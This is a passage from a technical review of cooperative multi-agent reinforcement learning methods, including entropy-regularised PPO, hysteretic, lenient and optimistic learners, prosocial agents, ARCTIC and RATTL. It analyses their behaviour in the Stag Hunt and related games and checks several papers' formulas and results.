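Forkel and colleagues got large cross-play gains from ordinary independent PPO, with no adversary, by raising the entropy weight. Their explanation starts from symmetry. Suppose that two players share these rewards:

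| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together can settle on action 1 or action 2, and gets 2 either way. The rules give no reason to prefer either action, so pairs in different runs settle on different ones. Two agents get −2 if one learned action 1 and the other learned action 2. The average over many runs is 0, whereas action 3 would give every pair 1.

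Other-play, the method from 2020, addresses this by swapping equivalent labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, separately for each player during training, so that conventions that depend on the labels stop working. But the designer has to know in advance which labels are equivalent. Forkel and colleagues prove that enough entropy has a similar effect without this knowledge. Above some threshold, policy gradient reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy treats equivalent actions alike. In the game above, the threshold lies between ε = 1.0 and ε = 1.2. After training, Forkel and colleagues remove the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

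The proof covers policies stored as a table and learners that follow the exact gradient. An earlier version also claimed convergence with noisy gradients, but the paper now includes a correction, because that part of the proof contained a mistake. The results in full-size Hanabi, where 25 is a perfect score, are nonetheless striking:

| Players | Self-play, low ε | Cross-play, low ε | Self-play, high ε | Cross-play, high ε |
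|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low weight is 0.01, and the high weight is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. In the two-player game, independent PPO with the high weight did better in cross-play than methods designed for it.

This weakens the Hanabi evidence for SRPO. Qu, Zhang and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.001 for both methods, a fiftieth of the weight that worked well in the full game. Their networks also had no memory, and Forkel and colleagues found that such networks need even more entropy. In the small two-player version of Hanabi, Lauffer and colleagues got much better cross-play with a weight of 0.05 than with 0.01. Independent PPO would probably have compared much better with SRPO if it had used a higher weight.

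The evidence from Overcooked is mixed. Qu, Zhang and colleagues found that varying the entropy weight alone, in their kitchen and in Tag, did not make agents work well with new partners. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in standard Overcooked kitchens could keep improving up to ε = 0.50, far higher than researchers normally try. But the standard kitchens have no private costs, so the main obstacle there is agreeing on a convention. Forkel and colleagues also removed the randomness before testing, which the SRPO procedure does not do.

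In principle, entropy can also prevent free-riding. In the public good game where one contributor is enough, the free-riding equilibria disappear without any caution once ε exceeds about 0.25, slightly above the 0.2 that Qu, Zhang and colleagues used in their example. Each player then contributes about 55% of the time. If both players afterwards always take their more probable action, they both contribute every time.

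High entropy fails when cooperation requires a very reliable partner. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for a shared reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up some reward to show him the animal, or end the game for a sure reward of 1. If showing it means giving up 3, she does better by showing it as long as Bob then guesses correctly at least 70% of the time. If it means giving up 8, he must be right at least 95% of the time. At the entropy weight needed to make separate runs agree, Bob guesses too randomly for that, so Alice learns to end the game. Removing the randomness after training does not help, because by then ending the game is her most probable action. In the memory card game Yokai, separate runs agreed only when the entropy weight was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

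A game that requires a very reliable partner is also hard for SRPO, even with little entropy, because SRPO's adversary makes the partner less reliable by design.

### Whether robustness carries over

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested cooperative agents on a much larger scale, with 82,620 experiments. Their 18 tasks involved robot hands, groups of drones, traffic signals and power grids. They disturbed the agents' observations, actions or environment, affecting either all the agents slightly or one agent more strongly. They then measured how well the agents performed during the disturbance and recovered afterwards. In the test closest to having a bad partner, one agent followed a random or hostile policy 20% of the time.

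Agents that scored higher in normal conditions also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to one kind of disturbance often did not carry over to another. A team that coped with small errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single agent received false observations. Good results with an unfamiliar partner are therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with a faulty sensor, and vice versa.

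The study also gives a reason to distrust comparisons with a single baseline. In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. A better combination of settings improved average robustness by 35% for ordinary algorithms and by 66% for algorithms designed to be robust. Letting all agents share one policy, as SRPO does in Hanabi, sometimes made teams less robust. Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave SRPO and independent PPO the same settings apart from the adversary, so their comparison isolates the adversary's effect, but it does not show that SRPO would still outperform independent PPO if each method used its best settings.

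## Would optimism work better than caution, and who can exploit it?

In the Stag Hunt, there is a good argument for a learner to be optimistic about its partner rather than cautious. While both players are still exploring, a hunt usually fails because the partner was trying out hare, so the failure says little about what stag will yield once the partner has learned. A successful hunt shows what the two can gain together. A learner that gives successes more weight than failures therefore estimates stag's eventual value more accurately, and if its partner does the same, both end up hunting stag. The argument fails if the partner never learns to cooperate.

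### Learning less from bad surprises

Because Lauer and Riedmiller's learner never lowers its estimates, a single lucky reward can leave one too high for good. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lowers them slowly instead. Write Q for the estimated value of an action and δ for the surprise, which in a one-round game is the reward minus Q. The rule is

Q ← Q + aδ if δ > 0, and Q ← Q + bδ otherwise, with a > b > 0.

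Suppose the estimate for stag is 0, a is 0.1 and b is 0.01. A successful hunt is a surprise of +5 and raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5, whereas a failed hunt is a surprise of −5 and lowers it from 0 to only −0.05. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning as b approaches a, and becomes Lauer and Riedmiller's rule as b approaches 0 and a approaches 1.

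With small steps, the estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall. This is the value stag would have if the partner's odds of hunting it were a/b times their true size. The cooperation threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.54 when b is half of a, and to 0.19 when b is a tenth of a. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, the learner with b = a/10 values stag at 4.1 instead of 0, so it prefers stag to hare before its partner has learned anything.

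However, the rule treats low rewards the same way whether they come from a partner's exploration or from bad luck. Suppose a third action pays 10 or −10 with equal probability, whatever the partner does. Its average payoff is 0, but the same learner estimates it at 8.2 and prefers it to mutual stag, which always pays 5. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that hysteretic learners do well in deterministic environments and tend to do worse when rewards are random.

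Lenient learning forgives bad outcomes early on and then stops forgiving them. Each action has a temperature T that starts high and falls as the agent takes the action more often. In a common version, which *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes, the learner ignores a bad surprise with probability

1 − exp(−KT),

where K is a constant. It always learns from good surprises. Suppose again that the estimate for stag is 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, K = 1 and T = 2. After a failed hunt the estimate stays at 0 with probability 86% and otherwise falls to −0.5, an average fall of 0.07. Once T has cooled to 0.1, the learner ignores only 10% of failures. On average, a lenient learner therefore behaves like a hysteretic learner whose b rises towards a, and its cooperation threshold rises back to 0.70.

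This gradual return to averaging helps when rewards are random. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) found that their lenient algorithm, LMRL2, was in the top rank more often than any of the earlier methods they compared it with. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that lenient neural networks were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the best joint policy in a task where agents carry an object together for random rewards.

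Both methods now appear mainly in textbooks and as baselines for newer algorithms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls hysteretic Q-learning foundational, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still presents it as a way to deal with partners' exploration.

The same idea works in policy gradient methods. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces every negative advantage with zero. This method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the rest. In the Stag Hunt, two such learners with an exact baseline and the same starting probability of playing stag would move towards mutual stag if that probability were at least about 0.28, compared with 0.70 for ordinary policy gradient.

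### Turning the adversary into a helper

Zhang and colleagues object that most of these methods are heuristics with no theory behind them. They derive optimism from the dual form by replacing the imaginary adversary with a helper:

V(X) = the maximum over p of { E_p[X] − KL(p, q)/μ } = (1/μ) log E[exp(μX)].

Here μ is the strength of optimism. The formula is the entropic value with λ = −μ, so at μ = 0.1 the gamble between 5 and −5 is worth 1.20 instead of −1.20. The cooperation threshold in the Stag Hunt falls quickly:

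| μ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for hunting stag** | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

In games with many steps, the helper can change the team's joint policy, including the learner's actions. Zhang and colleagues would have preferred a separate helper for each agent, but that problem is generally intractable.

Their main theorem gives the policy gradient for this objective. Ordinary policy gradient weights each action by its advantage A. The optimistic version uses exp(μA)/μ instead, and weights each situation by how often it would arise if the helper were choosing the actions. Subtracting the constant 1/μ leaves the average direction unchanged, so the weight is in effect

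(exp(μA) − 1)/μ.

For small μ this is close to A. For larger μ it grows exponentially as A increases but never falls below −1/μ. In the earlier example of two agents who each hunt stag 90% of the time, the advantages of +1.2 for a successful hunt and −8.8 for a hunt alone would count as +1.64 and −1.98 at μ = 0.5. One failure would then cancel slightly more than one success, instead of about seven.

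A second theorem covers deterministic policies, in which every agent always takes the same action in the same situation. Among these policies, optimistic learning can stop at every Nash equilibrium and nowhere else. The KL penalty prevents both the helper and the adversary from using actions that nobody plays. Optimism therefore doesn't help a pair that never hunts stag, and can only change the path learners take to an equilibrium.

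The theory assumes that all agents receive the same reward, which is not true in the Stag Hunt. The practical algorithm also assumes that the current state and joint action fully determine the next state. If chance affected the next state, the algorithm would average exponentials over lucky and unlucky transitions, and the agent would become optimistic about luck as well as about its partner. Hysteretic learning has the same weakness.

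Zhang and colleagues first tested optimism with exact values, so sampling noise could not affect the results. Two agents each moved around a ring of four positions. The best outcome was for both to stand at position 2, but if one slipped to a neighbouring position, both lost 10. Standing together at position 4 gave a smaller reward, but slips there did less harm. The risk-neutral agents mostly settled at position 4, and the optimistic agents at position 2.

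The second test used sampled experience. Two agents tilted a table to keep a ball in the centre, with ten training runs per method:

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic, μ = 0.04** | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| **Optimistic, μ = 0.01** | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| **Optimistic, μ = 0.003** | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| **Hysteretic Q-learning** | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 167.1 | 4.1 |

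The best optimistic setting beat hysteretic learning by 1.3 points. That difference is less than 1% of the return and about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their method consistently improves coordination, but only the ring shows a clear advantage, and that comparison did not include hysteretic learning.

### Caring about the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer change what the agent wants instead of how it treats risk. Their prosocial agent maximises

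(1 − w) × its own reward + w × its partner's reward,

where w = 0 is selfish and w = 0.5 values both rewards equally. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, this lowers the cooperation threshold to 0.7(1 − w), or 0.35 at w = 0.5. Hunting alone now looks less bad because the partner still gets its 2. Choosing hare beside a stag hunter looks worse, because it costs the partner 10.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in any two-player Stag Hunt, making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting points that lead to both players hunting stag. In their simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. A designer who controls only one agent may therefore increase that agent's own reward by making it prosocial.

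The benefit depended on the game. With five players on a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted stag, but one prosocial player had little influence when all the players were connected to each other. In a game where the lowest effort by any player determined the group's success, groups coordinated poorly even when all five players were prosocial.

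Two grid games also gave different results. In the first game, the agents could pick young plants for 1 point or wait until the plants matured, when picking one gave both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped here because its waiting made it easy for the other agent to learn to wait. In the second game, the stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training it usually caught that agent alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

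Prosocial learners need to see their partner's reward, so they are not independent learners. Adding that reward to their own also makes their total reward noisier when they have little influence on their partner's outcome.

Prosociality and optimism also fail against different partners. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a prosocial agent with w = 0.5 values cooperating at 3 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, and values defecting at 2.5 and 1 respectively. It therefore always cooperates, and gets 0 against a defector. Optimism cannot make an agent cooperate here, because defecting pays more whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, the prosocial agent chooses hare against a partner who always hunts hare, because hunting stag alone would lower their combined reward from 4 to −3.

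### How much an optimist can lose

Suppose a learner has cooperated for a long time and values stag at 5, and its partner then switches permanently to hare. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 needs four failed hunts before its estimate for stag drops below 2, the value of hare. A hysteretic learner with b = 0.01 needs 36. Each failed hunt earns 7 less than hunting hare, so the first learner loses 28 in total and the second loses 252.

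A partner who cooperates occasionally can do the learner more harm. If the partner hunts stag 30% of the time, the hysteretic learner values stag at about 3.1 and keeps hunting it for as long as the game lasts. It averages −2 per round instead of the 2 it would get from hunting hare. In this Stag Hunt, the partner gains nothing from the learner's mistake. In versions where hunting hare yields more when the other player hunts stag, a partner could gain by hunting stag just often enough to keep the learner doing so.

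An agent can partly protect itself against this if it can recognise what kind of partner it has, or if it limits how much it is willing to lose.

### Risk-seeking learners that watch their partner

*Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) combined risk-seeking exploration with a model of the partner. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* presents a later version of the same method, ARSP, and reports the same test scores, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

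An ARSP agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. To choose an action, it adds two bonuses to each action's average return. One is a weighted average that favours the highest returns, and the other measures the spread of the upper half of the distribution. Both bonuses shrink during training, so the agent eventually chooses by average return alone. The risk-seeking level is fixed in advance, and both papers leave adjusting it during play to future work.

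The agent adapts through a second part of its network, which learns to predict the partner's actions and shares its early layers with the part that estimates the value of actions. During testing the agent receives no rewards, but it keeps training the predictor on what the partner does. This changes the shared layers and can therefore change the agent's choices. The training objective doesn't guarantee that those choices improve, so the evidence that they do is experimental.

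The iterated games lasted ten rounds. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together earned each agent 2, hunting hare earned 1 and hunting stag alone earned −10, so stag was the better choice only if the partner hunted it with probability above about 0.92. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earned 2, mutual defection earned 0, defecting against a cooperator earned 3 and cooperating against a defector earned −1. The agents saw only the previous round's result, so they could respond to a defection but could not tell when the last round had come. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a grid each gained 5 for catching a monster together, and an agent that met it alone lost 10. In Escalation, they had to keep stepping onto a moving light together, and the penalty for being left alone grew with the length of their streak.

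| Game | Cooperative partner: no model | Cooperative partner: with model | Defecting partner: no model | Defecting partner: with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | 20 | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 20 | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| **Monster-Hunt** | 20.62 | 21.36 | −15.03 | −12.07 |
| **Escalation** | 9.45 | 11.3 | −0.545 | 0.175 |

Without the partner model, the agent hunted stag in all ten rounds beside a partner who never joined in. With the model, it hunted stag alone about 0.85 times per game on average, but still scored much less than the 10 it would have earned by hunting hare throughout. The agent's initial trust does better than always hunting hare only if at least 48% of its partners cooperate. In Monster-Hunt the model made little difference, and the agent still lost 12 points to a defector.

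The results are also weaker evidence for a risk-seeking objective than the papers suggest. A separate baseline, R-IQN, chose its actions with the same risk measure but had no fading bonus, and it failed to find cooperation in either iterated game. Removing the bonus from ARSP made learning slower and less reliable in the grid games. This suggests that risk-seeking helps as a temporary aid to exploration, which is also how lenient learning works.

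### Cooperation on a budget

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, limit the agent's losses instead of trying to identify its partner. Their algorithm, ARCTIC, treats past gains as capital that the agent can risk.

They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In the Stag Hunt, R, S, T and P are 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.25. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are 0.75, 0, 1 and 0.25. An agent that always defects gets at least 0.25 per round in either game, and this is its safe value. Write c for the agent's capital, which normally starts at 0. Each round has three steps:

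1. The agent assumes that its partner is hostile with probability 1 − c, and with probability c that it rewards cooperation in later rounds.
2. It plays the best reply to this mixed belief.
3. It adds its expected reward minus 0.25 to c, up to a maximum of 1.

In the Stag Hunt, a successful hunt adds 0.75 to the capital and a failed one removes 0.25. A partner who has earned complete trust can therefore betray the agent four times before the capital is gone.

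Roman and colleagues prove that an agent cannot cooperate without risking exploitation. But as it gains from cooperating, it can take more risk. If cooperation returns as much as it puts at risk, the probability with which the agent can cooperate grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round. An agent that starts by risking 1% can reach full cooperation with a reciprocating partner in about ten rounds, however long the game lasts.

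Losses can exceed the capital. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roman and colleagues use in their simulations, the prospect of future cooperation is so valuable that a capital of about 0.03 can justify hunting stag, even though a failed hunt loses 0.25.

They also trained neural-network agents and tested them over 100 rounds. The ordinary agent in the table is an unmodified actor-critic learner, and the trusting agent always expects cooperation to be rewarded.

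| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: own kind | Prisoner's Dilemma: defector | Stag Hunt: own kind | Stag Hunt: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| **Trusting** | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
| **ARCTIC, capital starts at 0** | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| **ARCTIC, capital starts at 1** | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |

ARCTIC lost almost nothing to defectors, but two ARCTIC agents without starting capital barely cooperated in the Stag Hunt. Each waited for gains that only the other's cooperation could provide. Starting with a capital of 1 raised their score from 27.02 to 73.36 and lowered the score against a defector by only 0.25 points.

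Whether this protection is worth having depends on how common defectors are. Against an ordinary partner in the Stag Hunt, ARCTIC with starting capital scored 95.19, while another ordinary agent scored 99.53. It lost 4.3 points against ordinary partners and gained 24.5 against a defector, so it does better overall if more than about 15% of partners defect and the rest are ordinary. Its ordinary partners also did worse, with their scores falling to 81.92.

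Using ARCTIC requires knowing the game's safe value and which behaviour counts as cooperation, and both are hard to determine in larger environments. Roman and colleagues also acknowledge that ARCTIC does not stop a partner from taking an unfair share. A partner who leaves the agent slightly above its safe value can keep most of the gains from cooperation without using up the agent's capital.

### Does optimism survive lasting noise?

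Ganguly and colleagues, whose RATTL algorithm damps the learning step, claim that optimistic learners do not sustain cooperation when the partner stays noisy. But they did not test a hysteretic or lenient learner, and the claim is unlikely to hold equally for both.

Suppose the partner hunts stag 80% of the time throughout. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 values stag at about 3 on average. From there, two failures in a row push its estimate below the value of hare, which happens about once every 30 hunts. The hysteretic learner with b = 0.01 values stag at about 4.8, and it would take 34 failures in a row to push its estimate that low. A lenient learner withstands failures just as well at first, but once it stops ignoring them it becomes as vulnerable as the ordinary learner.

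The hysteretic learner's patience makes it just as slow to react when its partner has stopped cooperating for good. If the partner settles at 50% cooperation, the learner also keeps hunting stag for an average payoff of 0, when hunting hare would give it 2. Accepting the lower payoff makes sense if the partner is still learning and will become more reliable, but otherwise the loss is permanent. Running hysteretic and lenient learners in the same Stag Hunt as RATTL, with some partners who stay noisy and others who drift away from cooperation, would show how much patience helps or hurts.

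## Can caution in the learning step, instead of the objective, keep cooperation alive?

An optimistic learner responds less to bad results. RATTL, the algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues, responds less to the result of every stag hunt, good or bad, when the partner is hard to predict. This is meant to stop noise from ending existing cooperation. RATTL can help, but how much depends on the baseline it compares rewards with, and the effect is small at the damping strength used in the main experiment. Several of the paper's formulas are wrong, and its main experiment used a partner that did not learn.

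The fuller version of the paper appeared in May 2026 at a workshop on adaptive and learning agents. According to its page, ALA (2025), the workshop uses double-blind peer review and also invites preliminary results.

### Why move the caution?

In the Stag Hunt, an objective meant to protect the agent from its partner makes cooperation harder, which Ganguly and colleagues call the EVaR paradox. In their approximation, which subtracts β standard deviations from the average reward, the agent hunts stag if

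10q − 5 − 10β√(q(1 − q)) ≥ 2.

Solving the paper's condition for β = 1 gives a threshold of about 0.94, compared with 0.70 for a risk-neutral agent. The paper's formula for the new threshold, p* + β√(p*(1 − p*))/10, gives only 0.746 because it divides by the payoff spread of 10 one time too many. The error understates the harm from caution. With the correction, caution still raises the threshold, and the case against a cautious objective in the Stag Hunt is stronger.

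Near the threshold, noise outweighs the average push towards stag or hare. Ganguly and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent should keep the ordinary reward objective and be cautious about its noisy learning steps instead.

Ganguly and colleagues also want a method that needs little information. RATTL uses the agent's own reward and both players' actions, but not the partner's rewards, parameters or learning rule. This makes it much easier to use than methods that predict how the partner will learn. The researchers acknowledge the corresponding weakness that RATTL is not designed to steer the partner towards cooperation.

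### How RATTL works

The agent keeps a running estimate of how often its partner hunts stag, written q̂ here. After each round it does the following, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the estimate changes:

1. It multiplies q̂ by 1 − s, and adds s if the partner hunted stag.
2. It calculates the variance v = q̂(1 − q̂). This is 0 for a partner who always does the same thing and 0.25 for one who seems to choose by coin toss.
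3. It adjusts the damping strength β, raising it if its reward has fallen since the previous round.
4. It calculates the trust factor κ = 1/(1 + βv).
5. It subtracts a baseline b, the average of its past rewards, from its latest reward. If it hunted stag, it multiplies the result by κ.
6. It takes an ordinary policy-gradient step with this number as the advantage.

A positive β makes κ less than 1 and shrinks the step after a stag hunt. A negative β enlarges it.

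| Estimated chance that the partner hunts stag | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **κ at β = −1** | 1 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| **κ at β = 1** | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| **κ at β = 4** | 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The damping is strongest when the evidence about the partner is mixed. Suppose a partner has always hunted stag, s is 0.1, and the partner then switches to hare for good. The first failed hunt lowers q̂ to 0.9. After about seven failures, q̂ is near one half and the damping peaks. After 22, q̂ is about 0.1 and the steps are nearly full size again. An agent with this rule reacts slowly to a few odd choices but regains its normal speed once the partner has clearly changed. This is sensible because exploration and lasting drift look alike at first.

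However, the difference is slight at β = 1. The variance cannot exceed 0.25, so κ never falls below 0.8. A drop in the agent's stag probability that would otherwise take 20 failed hunts takes at most about 25, if the baseline stays the same. Ganguly and colleagues write that κ approaches 0 when the partner is as uncertain as possible, but their formula gives κ = 1/(1 + β/4) in that case. Shrinking the steps to a tenth of their size would require β = 36.

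### Does damping lower the cooperation threshold?

The main theorem states that RATTL lowers the threshold above which a learner moves towards stag. Whether it does depends on the baseline.

Write Q for stag's average reward, 10q − 5. The average change in the agent's score for stag is proportional to

p(1 − p)[κ(Q − b) − (2 − b)],

so stag becomes more likely when κ(Q − b) is greater than 2 − b. Ganguly and colleagues use the same condition in their proof sketch. With κ = 1 the baseline cancels and the threshold is 0.7.

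The baseline also drops out in another case. If b equals the agent's current average reward, pQ + 2(1 − p), the bracket becomes

(Q − 2)[p + κ(1 − p)].

The second factor is always positive, so κ changes how fast the agent learns but not the direction, and the threshold stays at 0.7. The baseline here, the expected reward under the current policy, is a common choice. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it as the least-squares baseline and notes that it nearly minimizes variance.

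With any other baseline the threshold moves to

q = 0.7 − βv(b − 2)/10.

Solving this with v = q(1 − q), as if the agent's estimate of its partner were correct, gives the following thresholds:

| Baseline b | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = −1** | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **β = 1** | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| **β = 4** | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

If an agent remembers only successful hunts, its baseline is 5. Another success has an advantage of 0, a failed hunt −10, and hunting hare −3. Damping can weaken only the updates from failed hunts, so RATTL behaves much like a hysteretic learner. An agent whose hunts have mostly failed has a baseline of 0. Damping now weakens the updates from successful hunts too, while hare keeps its full advantage of +2. RATTL would therefore make it harder for an agent that has lost cooperation to return to stag when it meets a newly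 reliable partner.

The lower threshold is also temporary, because old rewards drop out of the average that sets the baseline b. Ganguly and colleagues do not specify how many past rewards the average includes. Suppose it covers 100 rounds, all of them successful hunts, and the partner then starts to hunt stag only 65% of the time. At β = 1, the agent keeps moving towards stag only while b is above about 4.2. Hunting stag now yields 1.5 on average, which brings b down to 4.2 after about 23 rounds. If the partner has not gone back to hunting stag more often by then, the agent starts to move towards hare.

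When the partner hunts stag less than 70% of the time, hare has the higher payoff, and a learner that still moves towards stag gives up the difference. At β = 1 this loss is at most 0.7 per round, since stag is worth 1.3 when the partner hunts it 63% of the time. At β = 4, with the baseline still at 5, the agent would keep moving towards stag even when the partner hunts it only 41% of the time. Stag is then worth about −0.9, so the agent gets about 2.9 less per round than it would from hare. A lower threshold benefits the agent only if the partner becomes reliable again.

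### Why scaling one action changes the direction of learning

Ganguly and colleagues damp only the stag steps because hare's reward does not depend on the partner. They argue that damping the hare steps too would introduce a bias without reducing any noise. In fact, treating stag and hare differently biases the average direction. If the agent multiplied both kinds of step by the same κ, the threshold would stay at 0.7 for any baseline.

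*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains the general reason. The action probabilities add up to 1, so the changes that a learning step makes to them add up to 0. A baseline that is the same for every action multiplies this sum and so has no effect on average, but one that differs between actions does not factor out and can change the average direction of the step. RATTL scales stag's reward by κ and in effect uses a baseline of κb for stag and b for hare.

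A baseline can affect which action a learner settles on even without this bias. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports an experiment with three actions that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs settled on a worse action with the baseline that minimises variance, but none did with a larger baseline or with the policy's expected reward as the baseline. The choice of baseline didn't change the average direction of learning, but it changed how the learner reacted to the actions it sampled. A fair comparison between RATTL and an ordinary learner therefore has to give both the same baseline.

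Hysteretic learning is biased on purpose, and a bias towards stag can help while a partner is temporarily unreliable. But in RATTL the bias depends on the agent's recent rewards and can change sign.

The reasoning behind damping only stag leads to a different rule in other games. In the public good game where one contributor is enough, the selfish action, holding back, is the one with the variable reward, so the agent would damp that action instead.

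### The printed threshold formula

The theorem gives the new threshold as

p* − βp*(1 − p*)/10,

with further terms for large β. Compared with the correct first-order shift, this leaves out the factor b − 2, so it holds only when the baseline is 3. A change of units exposes the error. If every reward in the game is ten times as large, both sides of the learning condition grow tenfold and the threshold should stay the same. The printed shift instead becomes ten times smaller.

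Ganguly and colleagues use the formula to predict thresholds at β = 1 in three games. Two of the predictions do not match it:

| Game, as named in the paper | Both stag, hare, stag alone | Risk-neutral threshold | Printed prediction | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | 5, 2, −5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.679 |
| **Chicken** | 4, 2, −1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
| **Pure coordination** | 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.259 |

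No baseline could produce the two mismatched predictions at β = 1. Even if the agent remembered only successful hunts, the threshold would be 0.63 in the Stag Hunt and 0.50 in Chicken.

The paper also gives percentages for how much the range of partners that leads to cooperation expands, such as 17% in the Stag Hunt. But these percentages actually measure the fall in the threshold. Using the value from the formula, the range from the threshold up to 1 grows from 0.30 to 0.321, or by 7%.

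Despite their different names, all three games are Stag Hunts, because the second action gives the same payoff whatever the partner does. In the usual game of Chicken, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, which is not the case here. In the pure coordination game, the threshold is below one half, so mutual cooperation is already the risk-dominant equilibrium and safety no longer conflicts with reward.

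Under replicator dynamics, RATTL leaves the unstable equilibrium at 0.7. The replicator equation compares each action with the population's current average payoff, and with that baseline κ affects only the speed. This contradicts the workshop version's corollary that the theorem extends to replicator dynamics and that RATTL moves the unstable equilibrium there too.

### Does damping filter out the noise?

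Even with an unchanged threshold, smaller steps could protect cooperation by letting the agent average over more rounds. At β = 1, with a partner who hunts stag 70% of the time, κ is 0.83 and the variance of the stag steps falls to 68% of its former value. Most of the variance therefore remains, although Ganguly and colleagues say that the damping cancels it exactly to first order.

Damping also weakens the useful part of each step. Multiplying an advantage by 0.83 scales its average and its standard deviation equally, so the agent learns no more about its partner from a single stag hunt than before, but one unlucky run can't move the policy as far. A lower learning rate has the same effect, without any model of the partner. A learner using steps that are always 20% smaller would be the natural comparison for RATTL at β = 1.

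Theory gives some support for small steps. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies learners in a population with rules for selecting partners, and proves that cooperation at first increases if the learning rate is small enough and behaviour varies enough across the population. In the long run, though, learning can end up near either pure cooperation or pure defection. The setting differs from a fixed pair in the Stag Hunt, but the result suggests that the learning rate alone can affect whether cooperation starts.

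Exploration by the partner is not always harmful. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) considers games in which the players' actions change the state of their environment. The number of stable outcomes and how cooperative those outcomes are depend jointly on how much the players explore and how much they value future rewards. As the title indicates, more exploration can help cooperation in such games. The argument for damping rests on a Stag Hunt with no changing state, so it may not apply to these games.

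### Adjusting the damping during play

A fixed β cannot suit every stage of learning. Ganguly and colleagues want strong damping while the partner is erratic and weak damping once cooperation is stable. Their rule doubles the agent's own reward to estimate the two players' total. If this estimate has fallen since the previous round, β rises in proportion to the fall, up to a cap. Otherwise, if β is above a target value β*, it falls toward β*.

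The estimate is correct only when both players choose the same action. After a failed hunt, the agent estimates a total of −10, but the true total is −3. If it then switches to hunting hare, the estimate rises to 4, so the rule treats the move away from cooperation as a recovery.

Because the rule compares only two rounds, it also responds to luck. A single failed hunt after a success lowers the estimate from 10 to −10 and raises β. A second failure leaves the estimate at −10, so β starts to shrink again. A partner who permanently switches to hare raises β once, while a partner who alternates between stag and hare raises it repeatedly. This may suit an algorithm meant to ignore temporary noise, but contrary to the paper's claim, the rule does not track whether cooperation is getting worse.

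In a game that stays noisy, the average β remains above its target, β*, because bad luck pushes β above β* and nothing in the rule pushes it below. The workshop version, however, states that the two become equal in expectation.

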